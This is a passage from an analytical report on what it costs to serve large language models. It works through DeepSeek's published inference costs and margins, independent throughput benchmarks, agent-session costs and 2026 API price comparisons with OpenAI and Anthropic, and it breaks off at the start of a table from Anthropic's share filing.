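DeepSeek's own total is $562,027. The $73 difference comes from rounding in the published token counts.

Subtracting the $87,072 cost leaves $474,955, a 545% markup on cost. The gross margin is $474,955 / $562,027, or 84.5%.

### Whether the figures fit together

DeepSeek also reported that a prefill server processed an average of 73,700 input tokens a second, including cache hits, and a decode server produced an average of 14,800 output tokens a second. At those speeds, the day's input would keep 95.5 servers busy around the clock and the output 131.4. The total, 226.9, is almost exactly the 226.75 servers that DeepSeek reported. The match shows that the speeds are averages over the whole day, not the best results of a test. It doesn't confirm the speeds, because DeepSeek probably calculated them from the same totals.

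A decode server costing $16 an hour generated 53 million tokens an hour, which works out to about $0.30 per million output tokens. Prefill cost about $0.06 per million input tokens, or $0.14 if the whole cost is assigned to tokens that missed the cache. R1's prices were about seven times the cost for output and four times the cost for uncached input.

The hardware could plausibly have done this work. Each prefill GPU processed about 4,000 uncached tokens a second. At 37 billion multiplications and as many additions per token, that is 0.3 quadrillion operations a second. DeepSeek measured a top speed of 1.35 quadrillion for GPUs of this generation. Attention might double the number of operations for texts of several thousand tokens, but the total would still be under half of the top speed.

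The published figures are also consistent with the H800's memory capacity. Users received 20 to 22 tokens a second on average, so each decode GPU must have been serving about 88 conversations at once. The average context length per output token was 4,989 tokens. At V3's 70 KB per token, 88 conversations of that length need 31 GB of cache, and an H800 has 80 GB of memory.

A speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second per user is slow, though, and a competitor promising 100 could not have matched DeepSeek's cost per token on the same chips. DeepSeek's throughput looks credible at that speed, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source setup that nearly matched it.

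### From theoretical revenue to real revenue

The revenue figure is much less reliable. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), DeepSeek said it earned less than $562,027 because V3 was priced much lower than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. It did not say how much each factor reduced revenue.

V3's standard prices at the time were $0.07 per million tokens for cached input, $0.27 for other input and $1.10 for output. At those prices, the same traffic would have brought in $280,560, almost exactly half the revenue at R1's prices, and the gross margin would have been 69%. If all the traffic had been paid for, revenue would have been between these two figures, depending on how users divided their requests between the models, and lower after the night discount.

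Free use has a larger effect. The table below assumes that free and paid traffic had the same mix of token types, and assigns the whole cost of the service to the paying customers. Its range of rents comes from Lee's *Rare insights into gross margin profile for a LLM model provider*, which puts long-term rents for the H100, the chip from which Nvidia derived the H800, at about $1.75 to $2.50 an hour.

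| Tokens billed | Revenue for the day | Margin at $1.75 | Margin at $2.00 | Margin at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, at R1 prices | $562,000 | 86% | 85% | 81% |
| All, at V3 prices | $281,000 | 73% | 69% | 61% |
| Half, at V3 prices | $140,000 | 46% | 38% | 22% |
| A quarter, at V3 prices | $70,000 | −9% | −24% | −55% |

If every token is billed, the disputed $2 hourly rent for an H800 hardly matters. The larger uncertainty is what share of tokens DeepSeek billed and at which prices. At that rent, DeepSeek would have covered its chip rental by billing 15.5% of the tokens at R1 prices or 31% at V3 prices.

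A company can also treat free use as a marketing expense, which leaves the margin on paid tokens as shown in the first two rows. The margin on API sales, where developers pay by the token, is therefore different from the margin on the whole service. *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* (张) relays a report that DeepSeek's gross margin on API sales was 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, while its chatbot earned nothing.

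DeepSeek's $87,072 cost figure also leaves out idle capacity, because it counts each server only while it was answering users. The service used 278 servers at its peak, and Atlas Cloud reproduces DeepSeek's explanation that it moved servers to research and training at night. A provider with no other work for its chips would have had to pay for all 278 servers for the full 24 hours, which costs $106,752. That lowers the margin to 81% at R1 prices and 62% at V3 prices.

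The figure also excludes staff, the storage system for the disk cache, and model development. 张 reports that in 2026 DeepSeek used more than 70% of its computing power to train new models. If the split was the same in February 2025, its total computing bill would have been at least $290,000 a day, more than the whole day's traffic would have earned at V3 prices.

Real revenue was much lower, according to later reporting. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cites two people with knowledge of the company's finances, who put revenue for January to July 2026 at about $70.7 million, roughly ten times the total for 2025. DeepSeek's 2025 revenue was therefore about $7 million. A year of days like the one in February would have brought in $205 million at R1 prices or $102 million at V3 prices, and cost $32 million in rent.

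Traffic and prices changed over the year, and DeepSeek picked a working day about five weeks after the release of R1, which had made its app famous. But even if average traffic was only a quarter of that day's, the year's rent would have been $8 million, more than the company's revenue. The service as a whole probably lost money in 2025, although DeepSeek may well have earned a wide margin on the tokens it did sell.

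### 155 trillion tokens a day

When DeepSeek released DeepInfer, it published a deployment document with new operating figures. Riley reports that one cluster was serving 155 trillion tokens a day, 200 times what the whole service handled on the February day, and that this traffic was worth $38 per GPU-hour at off-peak prices.

Like the 2025 revenue, the $38 is theoretical. Tencent Technology describes it as token counts multiplied by public prices, and notes that DeepSeek did not fully disclose the cluster's hardware, its costs or the share of traffic that customers paid for. The figure is more cautious than the 2025 one in that it uses off-peak prices, which are half the peak prices. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, in a version from shortly before V4.1-Flash, lists 35 of the week's 168 hours as peak. If traffic were even across the week, the average would be about $46.

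Token prices differ by type far more in 2026 than they did in 2025. Franzen gives V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices per million tokens as $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for other input and $0.60 for output, so one output token costs as much as 200 cached input tokens. A total of 155 trillion tokens is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many were of each type. The deployment document gives a cache hit rate of over 98%, which 卜 quotes in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, but this rate applies only to the short-lived sliding-window cache. It is not the share of input tokens that users get at the cached price.

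龙, in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*, describes an estimate by Zephyr, an investment researcher who posts on X. Zephyr assumed that 97% of the tokens were cached input, 2% other input and 1% output. The average value of a million tokens is then

0.97 × $0.003 + 0.02 × $0.15 + 0.01 × $0.60 = $0.0119

At that rate, 155 trillion tokens a day are worth $1.85 million, or about $76,900 an hour. Dividing by $38 per GPU-hour gives a cluster of about 2,000 GPUs.

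Zephyr also used DeepSeek's published maximum speeds for a single GPU, 80,000 input tokens a second in prefill and 16,000 output tokens a second in decode. In a million tokens of the assumed mix, the 20,000 uncached input tokens take 0.25 seconds and the 10,000 output tokens take 0.625 seconds. If loading the cached tokens takes no GPU time, a GPU earns $0.0119 for those million tokens in 0.875 seconds, or $49 an hour. The reported $38 an hour is 78% of that, close to the 80% of benchmark speed that Zephyr says DeepSeek reaches in production.

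The same calculation works for other mixes:

| Cached / other input / output | Value per million tokens | Value per year | GPUs implied by $38 | Share of maximum speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% / 1% / 0.5% | $0.0075 | $0.42 billion | 1,300 | 62% |
| 97% / 2% / 1% | $0.0119 | $0.67 billion | 2,000 | 78% |
| 90% / 7% / 3% | $0.0312 | $1.8 billion | 5,300 | 93% |
| 44% / 34% / 22% (as in February 2025) | $0.183 | $10.3 billion | 31,000 | 103% |

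The cluster size differs by a factor of 24 between the top and bottom rows, so the two published numbers alone are almost no help in estimating how many chips DeepSeek used. The value per GPU-hour varies much less. Whatever the mix, a GPU at full speed processes about $43 worth of uncached input an hour or generates about $35 worth of output, and cached tokens add to that value while using almost no GPU time. A figure near $38 is therefore plausible for any mix with a high share of cached input, if the published maximum speeds are right.

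Three pieces of evidence suggest that the share of cached input is high. With the February 2025 mix, the GPUs would have to exceed their maximum speed.

DeepSeek's disk storage also suggests that new tokens, meaning uncached input and output together, make up a smaller share of traffic than they did in February 2025. 卜 reports that DeepSeek has about 100 PiB of disk for the long-range cache and keeps the cache of agent sessions for three days and that of chatbot conversations for seven. At 890 bytes per token, the disk can hold the cache for about 127 trillion tokens, or 42 trillion new ones a day if DeepSeek saves every new token's cache for three days. New tokens would then make up at most 27% of the 155 trillion, compared with 56% of the February 2025 traffic.

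The third piece of evidence is the company's revenue. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports an annual rate of $1 billion in September 2026. That is far below the $10.3 billion in the table's last row and of the same order as the figures in the rows above it. Free chatbot traffic could explain some of the gap between list value and revenue, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of ten if most tokens come from agents. None of this evidence points specifically to 97%, and a cluster of 5,000 GPUs would fit it nearly as well as one of 2,000.

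### From $13 to $38 per chip-hour

The February 2025 traffic was worth $12.91 per GPU-hour ($562,027 over 43,536 GPU-hours). The October 2026 figure is 2.9 times as high, even though DeepSeek had cut its prices for uncached input and output by almost three quarters from R1's. At V4.1-Flash's off-peak rates, the 2025 traffic would have been worth $3.26 per GPU-hour, and the October 2026 figure is almost twelve times that.

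Engineering at DeepSeek accounts for only part of that increase. V4.1-Flash activates less than half as many parameters for each output token as V3 and R1 did, and DeepInfer runs on newer chips than the H800. A Blackwell B200, for example, reads its memory more than twice as fast as an H800. Cached input also contributes. It brings in about $9 of the $38 under Zephyr's mix, but at the new prices it would have brought in 2 cents per GPU-hour in the 2025 traffic.

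Output speed is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on the cache. In February 2025 a decode GPU wrote 1,850 tokens a second on average. At 80% of the published maximum, a GPU in the 2026 cluster writes about 12,800, seven times as many. The smaller number of active parameters could explain a factor of 2.3, which leaves a factor of about three for the newer chips, the 4-bit weights, the smaller cache and the software. The disclosures don't allow a finer split, apart from DeepSeek's estimate, reported by Riley, that checking only the most promising drafts, as DSpark does, raises throughput by 4% to 7% at the load of its live service.

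Newer chips also cost more to rent, so the value per GPU-hour can triple without changing the margin. A GPU that brings in $38 an hour and costs $5.89 has the same 84.5% margin as an H800 did at $2. Zephyr considered costs of $1.50 to $6 an hour, which give margins between 84% and 96%. Tencent Technology considers a less generous case, in which an operator's full cost is $10 per GPU-hour, and finds that the operator would break even by billing 26% of the $38.

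## Independent measurements of speed and cost

Several outside groups have run DeepSeek's published weights and measured the cost of serving the models, providing an independent check on DeepSeek's claims.

### Rebuilding the service on 96 chips

In May 2025 the SGLang team ran V3 on 12 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. The team used the methods DeepSeek had described that February: separate prefill and decode machines, expert parallelism, overlapped communication and expert balancing. LMSYS reported that, with 2,000-token prompts, each prefill server processed 52,300 input tokens a second and each decode server generated 22,300 output tokens a second.

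The team put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens. A server at that speed generates 80 million tokens an hour, so the figure implies a rent of $16 an hour per server, or $2 per GPU-hour, the same rate DeepSeek assumed. The $0.20 covers only decoding. Processing the prompts would cost about $0.085 per million input tokens at the same rent.

DeepSeek's own averages of 73,700 input and 14,800 output tokens a second are a misleading comparison, because they make the copy look slower at reading and faster at writing. DeepSeek's input figure includes cache hits, and without them it falls to 32,206. The averages also cover a whole day of uneven traffic, while the SGLang team tested at full load. The performance profile that DeepSeek published for its software is a fairer comparison.

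| Tokens a second per eight-GPU server | Prefill, without cache hits | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's live service, daily average | 32,206 | 14,800 |
| DeepSeek's published profile | 62,713 | 18,598 |
| SGLang, measured | 50,302 | 22,282 |
| SGLang, partly simulated | 59,337 | 17,373 |

The prefill tests in the last three rows used prompts of about 4,000 tokens, and SGLang's throughput was 20% below DeepSeek's profile. The SGLang team attributed most of that gap to uneven use of the experts, and simulating a perfect balance reduced it to about 5%. In decode, SGLang's measured throughput is higher than DeepSeek's because the test used shorter contexts (2,000 tokens) and put 256 conversations on each GPU, twice as many as in the profile. With 4,000-token contexts, 128 conversations per GPU and simulated speculative decoding, SGLang's throughput was 6.6% below the profile.

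The reproduction therefore supports DeepSeek's reported throughput, with some reservations. Each user received about 10 tokens a second, roughly half the speed DeepSeek gave its users. The team also tested the two phases separately, with prefill on four servers and decode on nine, for a total of 13, one more than the cluster had. In each test, the team assumed that the other phase kept up.

The same experiments show the gains that a smaller operator would miss. The full design reached up to 3.3 times the prefill throughput and 5.2 times the decode throughput of a model split over pairs of servers in the ordinary way. Expert balancing alone sped up prefill by a factor of 1.49 and decode by a factor of 2.54, but the team balanced the experts on the same kind of text that it used in the test, which inflates these gains. Overlapping communication with arithmetic sped up decode by 25.5% with 256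 conversations per GPU but slowed it by 27% with 32.

Later tests measured DeepSeek's models on other chips. vLLM's engineers reached about 2,200 tokens a second per H200 with the V3 family. On Nvidia's weaker H20, LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 16,500 input and 5,700 output tokens a second per server for R1. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 26,156 input and 13,386 output tokens a second per GPU in a GB200 rack, a cabinet in which a fast network joins 72 GPUs. The output rate is 4.8 times the H100's. Lower-precision number formats account for a factor of about 1.5, as the same rack produced 9,087 output tokens a second per GPU with the older formats. A GB200 GPU produces about 19 times as many output tokens a second as an H20 running a model of the same architecture, though the H20's prompts were twice as long.

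### How SemiAnalysis turns speed into cost

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that repeats such tests on many chips as the software changes. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, followed V4-Pro for the six weeks after its release on 24 April 2026. Their best result was a cost of $0.156 per million output tokens on racks of GB300 chips, with speculative decoding, 8,000-token prompts, 1,000-token answers and a speed of 50 tokens a second for each user.

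SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* divides the hourly cost of a GPU by the millions of tokens it produces in that hour. SemiAnalysis put a GB300 at $2.65 an hour in May. For tokens to cost $0.156 per million at that rate, each GPU must produce about 17 million an hour, or 4,700 a second.

This calculation has no separate term for utilisation, so it assumes the chip always runs at the measured speed. If the chip does so for only half the hours its owner pays for, the cost doubles to $0.31. The hourly figure may already include some allowance for this, because SemiAnalysis' *Total cost of ownership* lists expected utilisation as something such a figure can include.

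Two other assumptions lower the $0.156 figure. First, SemiAnalysis by default uses the hourly cost to a very large cloud company that owns its chips. It lists this as $1.17 for an H100, while Lee puts long-term rents at $1.75 to $2.50. Second, when prefill and decode run on separate chips, the dashboard divides by the decode chips or the prefill chips alone, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. The $0.156 therefore probably leaves out the cost of the chips that read the prompts.

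Suppose an operator needs 28 prefill GPUs for every 32 decode GPUs, as in one of SemiAnalysis's GB300 set-ups, rents its chips at the H100's mark-up and keeps them busy half the time. It would pay roughly $0.90 to $1.25 for a million output tokens and the eight million input tokens that go with them. That is still cheap for a model of this size, but six to eight times the headline figure.

### Speed targets and rack-scale hardware

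Mixture-of-experts models gain from racks because the chips that hold the experts exchange tokens twice in every expert layer, about 120 times for each step of R1. Inside a GB200 rack, each GPU can send 900 GB a second to the others. Between ordinary eight-GPU servers it can send 50. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares the rack with B200 servers, which use the same generation of chip, for prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each:

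| Tokens a second per user | GB200 rack, $ per million tokens | B200 servers, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 75 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.178 |
| 125 | 0.149 | 0.576 |
| 200 | 1.42 | 1.63 |
| 250 | 3.30 | 2.81 |

Costs are per million tokens, input and output combined. At 25 tokens a second, the batches are so large that each expert gets plenty of tokens even in a group of eight GPUs. At 125, the batches are smaller, and spreading the experts over more chips is more efficient. The rack does this over its fast network, with decode groups of 32 GPUs, while the B200 servers stay at eight. At 250, even the rack works best with groups of eight, so it has no advantage to offset its higher hourly cost, and its tokens cost more.

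In the table, going from 25 to 250 tokens a second multiplies the cost by 76 on the rack and by 64 on the servers, far more than the widest cost gap between the two systems.

V4-Pro behaves similarly. SemiAnalysis compared GB300 racks with eight-GPU B300 servers at three speeds. At the slowest, the rack cost $0.067 per million tokens and the servers cost $0.256, but at the fastest the rack cost slightly more ($1.28 against $1.16). At 200 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists costs from $1.41 to $5.92 depending on the Nvidia system, and AMD's MI355X can't reach that speed.

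Memory size matters too, because V4-Pro's weights take up about 800 GB. GB300 has 50% more memory and 50% more 4-bit compute than GB200, with the same memory bandwidth and network. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that GB300 had 2.83 times the throughput of GB200 at 27 tokens a second per user, because its larger memory could hold batches that did not fit on GB200. Below 20 tokens a second per user, serving costs were about the same on the two racks.

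### Six weeks of software

The chips in these tests did not change between April and June 2026, so the gains over that time came from software. On B200 servers at 50 tokens a second per user, output rose about 1.7-fold, from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt. SemiAnalysis counts 2.17 kilowatts for each GPU, including its share of the data centre's power use, so output per GPU rose from about 650 to 1,090 tokens a second.

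AMD's MI355X improved more than 100-fold in 26 days, but it started at one or two tokens a second per user, which was too slow for any customer to use. The first version ran the experts in 8 bits and sent much of the work through slow general-purpose code. AMD's engineers then wrote dedicated programs for each step and got the 4-bit weights working. The 1.7-fold improvement on Nvidia's chips is a better guide to how much software adds once a model runs properly.

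Serving V4-Pro on GB300 racks also became much cheaper. On 22 May, without speculative decoding, it cost an estimated $1.58 per million total tokens at 50 tokens a second per user, though SemiAnalysis warns that it had few measurements near that speed. By October, the dashboard listed the August release of V4-Pro at $0.065 at 64 tokens a second. Wider expert groups, more prefill chips and speculative decoding all helped. A little of the drop comes from a lower hourly cost ($2.31 instead of $2.65), and some may come from how the dashboard counts chips.

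DeepSeek's unusual designs make this early period harder. Shan and colleagues found that Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, contained a component written for lists of 4,096 numbers per token, while V4-Pro uses 7,168. After Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, the program ran V4-Pro for more than a week without crashing but produced corrupted text, which a benchmark that measured only speed would not have detected.

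### Long agent sessions

A fixed prompt of 8,000 tokens looks little like agent traffic, which now dominates, so *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replays 393 recorded coding sessions, most of them from Claude Code. The recordings keep the length, timing and repetition of each request but replace its text for privacy. A draft module would guess unnaturally well or badly on this filler text, so the benchmark uses an acceptance rate measured on real coding tasks. According to vLLM (2026), the median session has 43 turns, the median request has 142,000 input and 444 output tokens, and the cache covers more than 96% of the input.

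SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, from late September 2026, gives these costs at 50 tokens a second per user:

| System | V4-Pro, $ per million tokens | V4.1-Flash, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| B200 servers | about 0.007 | |
| B300 servers | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| GB200 rack | | 0.015 |
| GB300 rack | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| AMD MI355X servers | 0.018 | 0.006 |

A session of 43 median requests contains 6.1 million tokens. On B300 servers, it would cost about 7 cents with V4-Pro and 2.5 cents with V4.1-Flash. The costs are low because nearly all the tokens are cached input. The B200 figure can be calculated from the percentages on the page.

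At this speed, the racks lose their advantage, and the oldest Nvidia server in the table is the cheapest for V4-Pro. At 96 tokens a second per user, the GB300 is cheaper than the B200. SemiAnalysis measured 103,380 tokens a second per GB300 and 42,233 per B200, or about $0.006 and $0.011 per million tokens at its hourly costs. The listings show the GB300 as cheaper at 96 tokens a second than at 50, which is hardly possible with the same software, so they probably come from different versions.

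According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, AMD's chip matched the B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar until 21 August, when a vLLM update put the B200 ahead.

Much of the software work on agent traffic goes into finding cached text. V4's sliding window makes this especially difficult, because a server needs the window to resume a stored conversation. AMD's ATOM engine was discarding these windows, so it could not use 91% of the cached text it found, and its hit rate was 5.6%. Keeping selected windows raised the rate to 96%. In vLLM, moving V4's cache to ordinary memory when the GPU is full, instead of recomputing it, raised output by 82%.

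These results also give a rough check on DeepSeek's claim of $38 in list value per GPU-hour. A B300 that costs $2.26 an hour and serves V4.1-Flash at $0.004 per million tokens processes about 565 million tokens an hour. With Zephyr's mix of token types, those tokens would be worth about $7 at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, less than a fifth of the claim. No outside measurement has yet come near $38, but this test does not refute the claim. It predates DeepInfer, allows no disk cache, and probably used single servers rather than the decode groups of 64 to 128 chips that DeepSeek recommends.

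Like SemiAnalysis, Artificial Analysis tests agent traffic. Its benchmark, described in Daniel Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026), counts how many V4-Pro agents a megawatt can support when each agent gets 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second, with a limit on the wait for the first token.

### Models that outsiders cannot run

Outsiders can't run the same test on Claude, GPT or Gemini, so Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as a stand-in. They chose it because its 2.8 trillion parameters are in the range they believe Anthropic's largest models occupy. On GB300 racks, K3 costs $0.038 per million tokens in agent sessions at 50 tokens a second per user, 3.5 times as much as V4-Pro. This measures the cost of serving a model of K3's size and design, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's models share anything with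 K3 beyond size.

A closed model's speed and price can't show how efficiently it runs, because outsiders can't see the number of chips, the batch size or the share of idle time. Quilici and colleagues could not even recover the exact input to Anthropic's servers, since the company encrypts the model's reasoning and adds its own text to each request, so they had to estimate prompt lengths.

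## Prices and profit margins

The public evidence on what closed models cost to serve consists of price lists, company accounts and company statements. The most repeated claims about DeepSeek, that its models are 27 or 100 times cheaper than American ones, compare prices, not serving costs. Calculating relative costs from prices requires both sellers' gross margins. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published some of the relevant figures when it filed to sell shares in October 2026.

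### Two famous ratios

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for its reasoning model o1. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, so o1 was about 27 times as expensive for both. The gap was wider for cached input, which cost $7.50 per million tokens with o1 and $0.14 with R1.

The ratio of 27 between o1's and R1's prices overstated the gap between the two companies. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini, which it said matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science at medium reasoning effort. It cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, about twice as much as R1, so OpenAI could evidently sell this level of ability for far less than o1's price.

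The second ratio comes from tests by Artificial Analysis, which ran DeepSeek's V4-Flash and several rivals through the nine benchmarks of its Intelligence Index in August 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) gives the average cost per test as 3 cents for V4-Flash, $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 therefore cost 105 times as much as V4-Flash.

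This is a better measure than a price list because it includes the number of tokens each model used. At list prices, Fable 5 was 71 times as expensive as V4-Flash for input, 179 times for output and 357 times for cached input. The same number of tokens would have cost 134 times as much on Fable 5 with the mix of token types in DeepSeek's February 2025 traffic, and 201 times as much with the mix that Zephyr assumed for the 2026 cluster. The measured ratio is lower than both, so V4-Flash probably used more tokens per test, about 1.3 times as many as Fable 5 assuming the first mix and 1.9 times assuming the second.

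The models also differed in quality. V4-Flash scored 50 out of 100, while Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 all scored at least nine points more. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which also scored 50, would have been a fairer comparison than Fable 5.

A finished task costs more than a test run, because somebody has to deal with the failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V4-Flash solves half of a company's tasks at 3 cents each and Fable 5 solves 80% at $3.15 each, and that an employee needs ten minutes, or $10 of paid time, to repair each failure. The average task then costs $5.03 with V4-Flash and $5.15 with Fable 5, so the company saves only about 2% by using V4-Flash, even though Fable 5 costs 105 times as much to run. If software could detect each failure and retry the task until the model succeeded, with no staff time, a solved task would cost an average of 6 cents with V4-Flash and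 $3.94 with Fable 5, or about 66 times as much.

### What agents pay for cached text

The widest price gaps are in cached input, which makes up most of an agent's traffic. Franzen calculated the cost for an agent that sends the same 500,000 tokens with each of 100 requests, for a total of 50 million cached tokens. At early September 2026 prices, reading them cost $0.15 on V4.1-Flash outside peak hours, $20 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 on Claude Opus 5. The two closed models were therefore 133 and 167 times as expensive for cached input, compared with 27 and 33 times for uncached input.

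These figures leave out new input, output and any charge for storing text in the cache. The gap is smaller for a whole request. SemiAnalysis's median coding request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. With 96% of the input cached, it cost about 0.15 cents on V4.1-Flash and 10.8 cents on Opus 5, or 71 times as much.

On 1 September, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, which cost the same for input and output but only $0.25 per million tokens for cached input, down from $1. Woolf (2026) estimates in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use, because cached tokens are 96% to 99% of an agent's tokens. But they are a smaller share of its bill: in the median request above, they accounted for 63% of the cost on Fable 5, so the bill fell 47%, from 21.5 cents to 11.3 cents.

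### The price cuts of 2026

Woolf lists the price cuts that OpenAI and Anthropic made over the summer and autumn. The table also includes Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, and Claude Haiku. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, listed as input / output / cached input.

| Date | Model | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 |
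| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.50 / 15 | 2 / 12 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5, then 5.1 | 10 / 50 / 1 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Sol | 4 / 20 / 0.40 | 2 / 10 / 0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-6 Luna | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5, then 5.5 | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
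| 29 September | GPT-6 Sol, then GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.20 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |
| by mid-October | Claude Haiku 4.5, then 5.5 | 1 / 5 | 0.10 / 0.50 for prompts up to 100,000 tokens |

Some of these rows show a lower price for the same model, and others show a new model that took over an old one's role. Only the July and August cuts are certain to be for the same model.

DeepSeek's prices rose. V4-Flash cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output when it came out in April. V4.1-Flash costs $0.15 and $0.60 off-peak and twice that at peak times. By October, GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5 were both cheaper than V4.1-Flash's off-peak rates for uncached input and output. Franzen lists two models that were already cheaper when V4.1-Flash launched, Meta's Muse Spark Contributor at $0.10 and $0.20 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash at $0.10 and $0.30.

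According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Haiku prompts over 100,000 tokens cost five times as much as shorter ones, at $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output. The median coding request is above that limit, so coding agents often pay the higher price. Anthropic also says caching saves up to 90%, which implies a cached input price as low as $0.01 for short prompts and $0.05 for long ones.

The next table applies these prices to the 50 million cached tokens in Franzen's example and to the median coding request. It leaves out charges for writing to the cache and any OpenAI surcharge for long prompts.

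| Model | 50 million cached tokens | Median coding request | Ratio to V4.1-Flash off-peak, per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | 0.15 cents | 1 |
| V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.30 | 0.31 cents | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 0.22 cents | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $2.50 | 1.1 cents | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5.00 | 2.9 cents | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10.00 | 5.9 cents | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $12.50 | 11.3 cents | 74 |

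DeepSeek is still cheaper than GPT-6 Luna only on cached text, where Luna costs 3.3 times as much. This makes V4.1-Flash cheaper for agents off-peak, but at peak times Luna is cheaper unless about 99% of the tokens come from the cache. DeepSeek's peak hours are 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC on weekdays, so a developer in New York would usually pay the off-peak rate during the working day. For a short chat with no cached text, Luna and Haiku are cheaper at any hour. These comparisons don't account for quality or for the different numbers of tokens the three models may need for the same task.

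In November, Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches private firms, still listed the September prices for Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output until 31 December 2026, and both prices will double on 1 January, according to *硅谷AI杀疯了，DeepSeek们的性价比还剩多少？*, an article in the Chinese technology publication 钛媒体.

### Subscriptions and independent hosts

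Many users of closed models pay a fixed monthly fee instead of the list price. SemiAnalysis measured how much use each company's plan allows and valued it at API prices, assuming that 96.6% of the tokens were cached input. According to 钛媒体's report of the results, Anthropic's $200 plan allows about $11,700 worth of Opus 5.5 use a month, or 59 times the fee.

A subscriber who uses the whole allowance therefore pays the equivalent of about $0.003 per million cached tokens, $0.07 for other input and $0.34 for output. That is no more than V4.1-Flash costs off-peak, and the model is much stronger, so the 39-fold price gap in the table applies to API customers but not to the heaviest subscribers. Few subscribers use their whole allowance, so Anthropic's average revenue per token is higher than these prices.

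If serving those tokens cost Anthropic 15% of the API price, a subscriber who used the whole allowance would pay $200 a month and cost about $1,760 to serve. Casual subscribers would have to make up the difference, so the plans' prices and the effective price that heavy users pay are poor evidence about serving costs.

Prices from independent hosts are better evidence of what DeepSeek's models cost to serve, because the MIT licence lets any company serve V4.1-Flash and a host without other income has to cover its costs. Measurements by SemiAnalysis indicate what such a host could afford to charge. SemiAnalysis put the hardware cost of agent sessions with V4.1-Flash at $0.004 per million tokens on B300 servers, while DeepSeek's off-peak prices average $0.0119 per million on Zephyr's mix.

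| Host | Cost per million tokens | Margin at DeepSeek's off-peak price |
|---|---|---|
| Owns its chips, always busy | $0.004 | 66% |
| Owns its chips, busy half the time | $0.008 | 33% |
| Rents its chips at 1.5 times the owner's cost, busy half the time | $0.012 | −1% |
| Rents its chips at 2.1 times the owner's cost, busy half the time | $0.017 | −41% |

The two rental rows use the same mark-up range as the previous section, from the cost of owning an H100 to its long-term rent. DeepSeek's off-peak price is above the cost of a well-run service, but a small host that rents its chips would make no profit at that price. DeepSeek's own costs may be lower than any in the table, because its decode groups are larger and its disk cache avoids more recomputation.

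### What Anthropic's accounts show

Of the three big closed laboratories, only Anthropic has a prospectus with audited-style detail about computing costs. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives results up to June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. Anthropic's reported "compute and infrastructure expense" covers more than answering customers' requests. The first-quarter expense in the table is the nine-month total minus the other two quarters.

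| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
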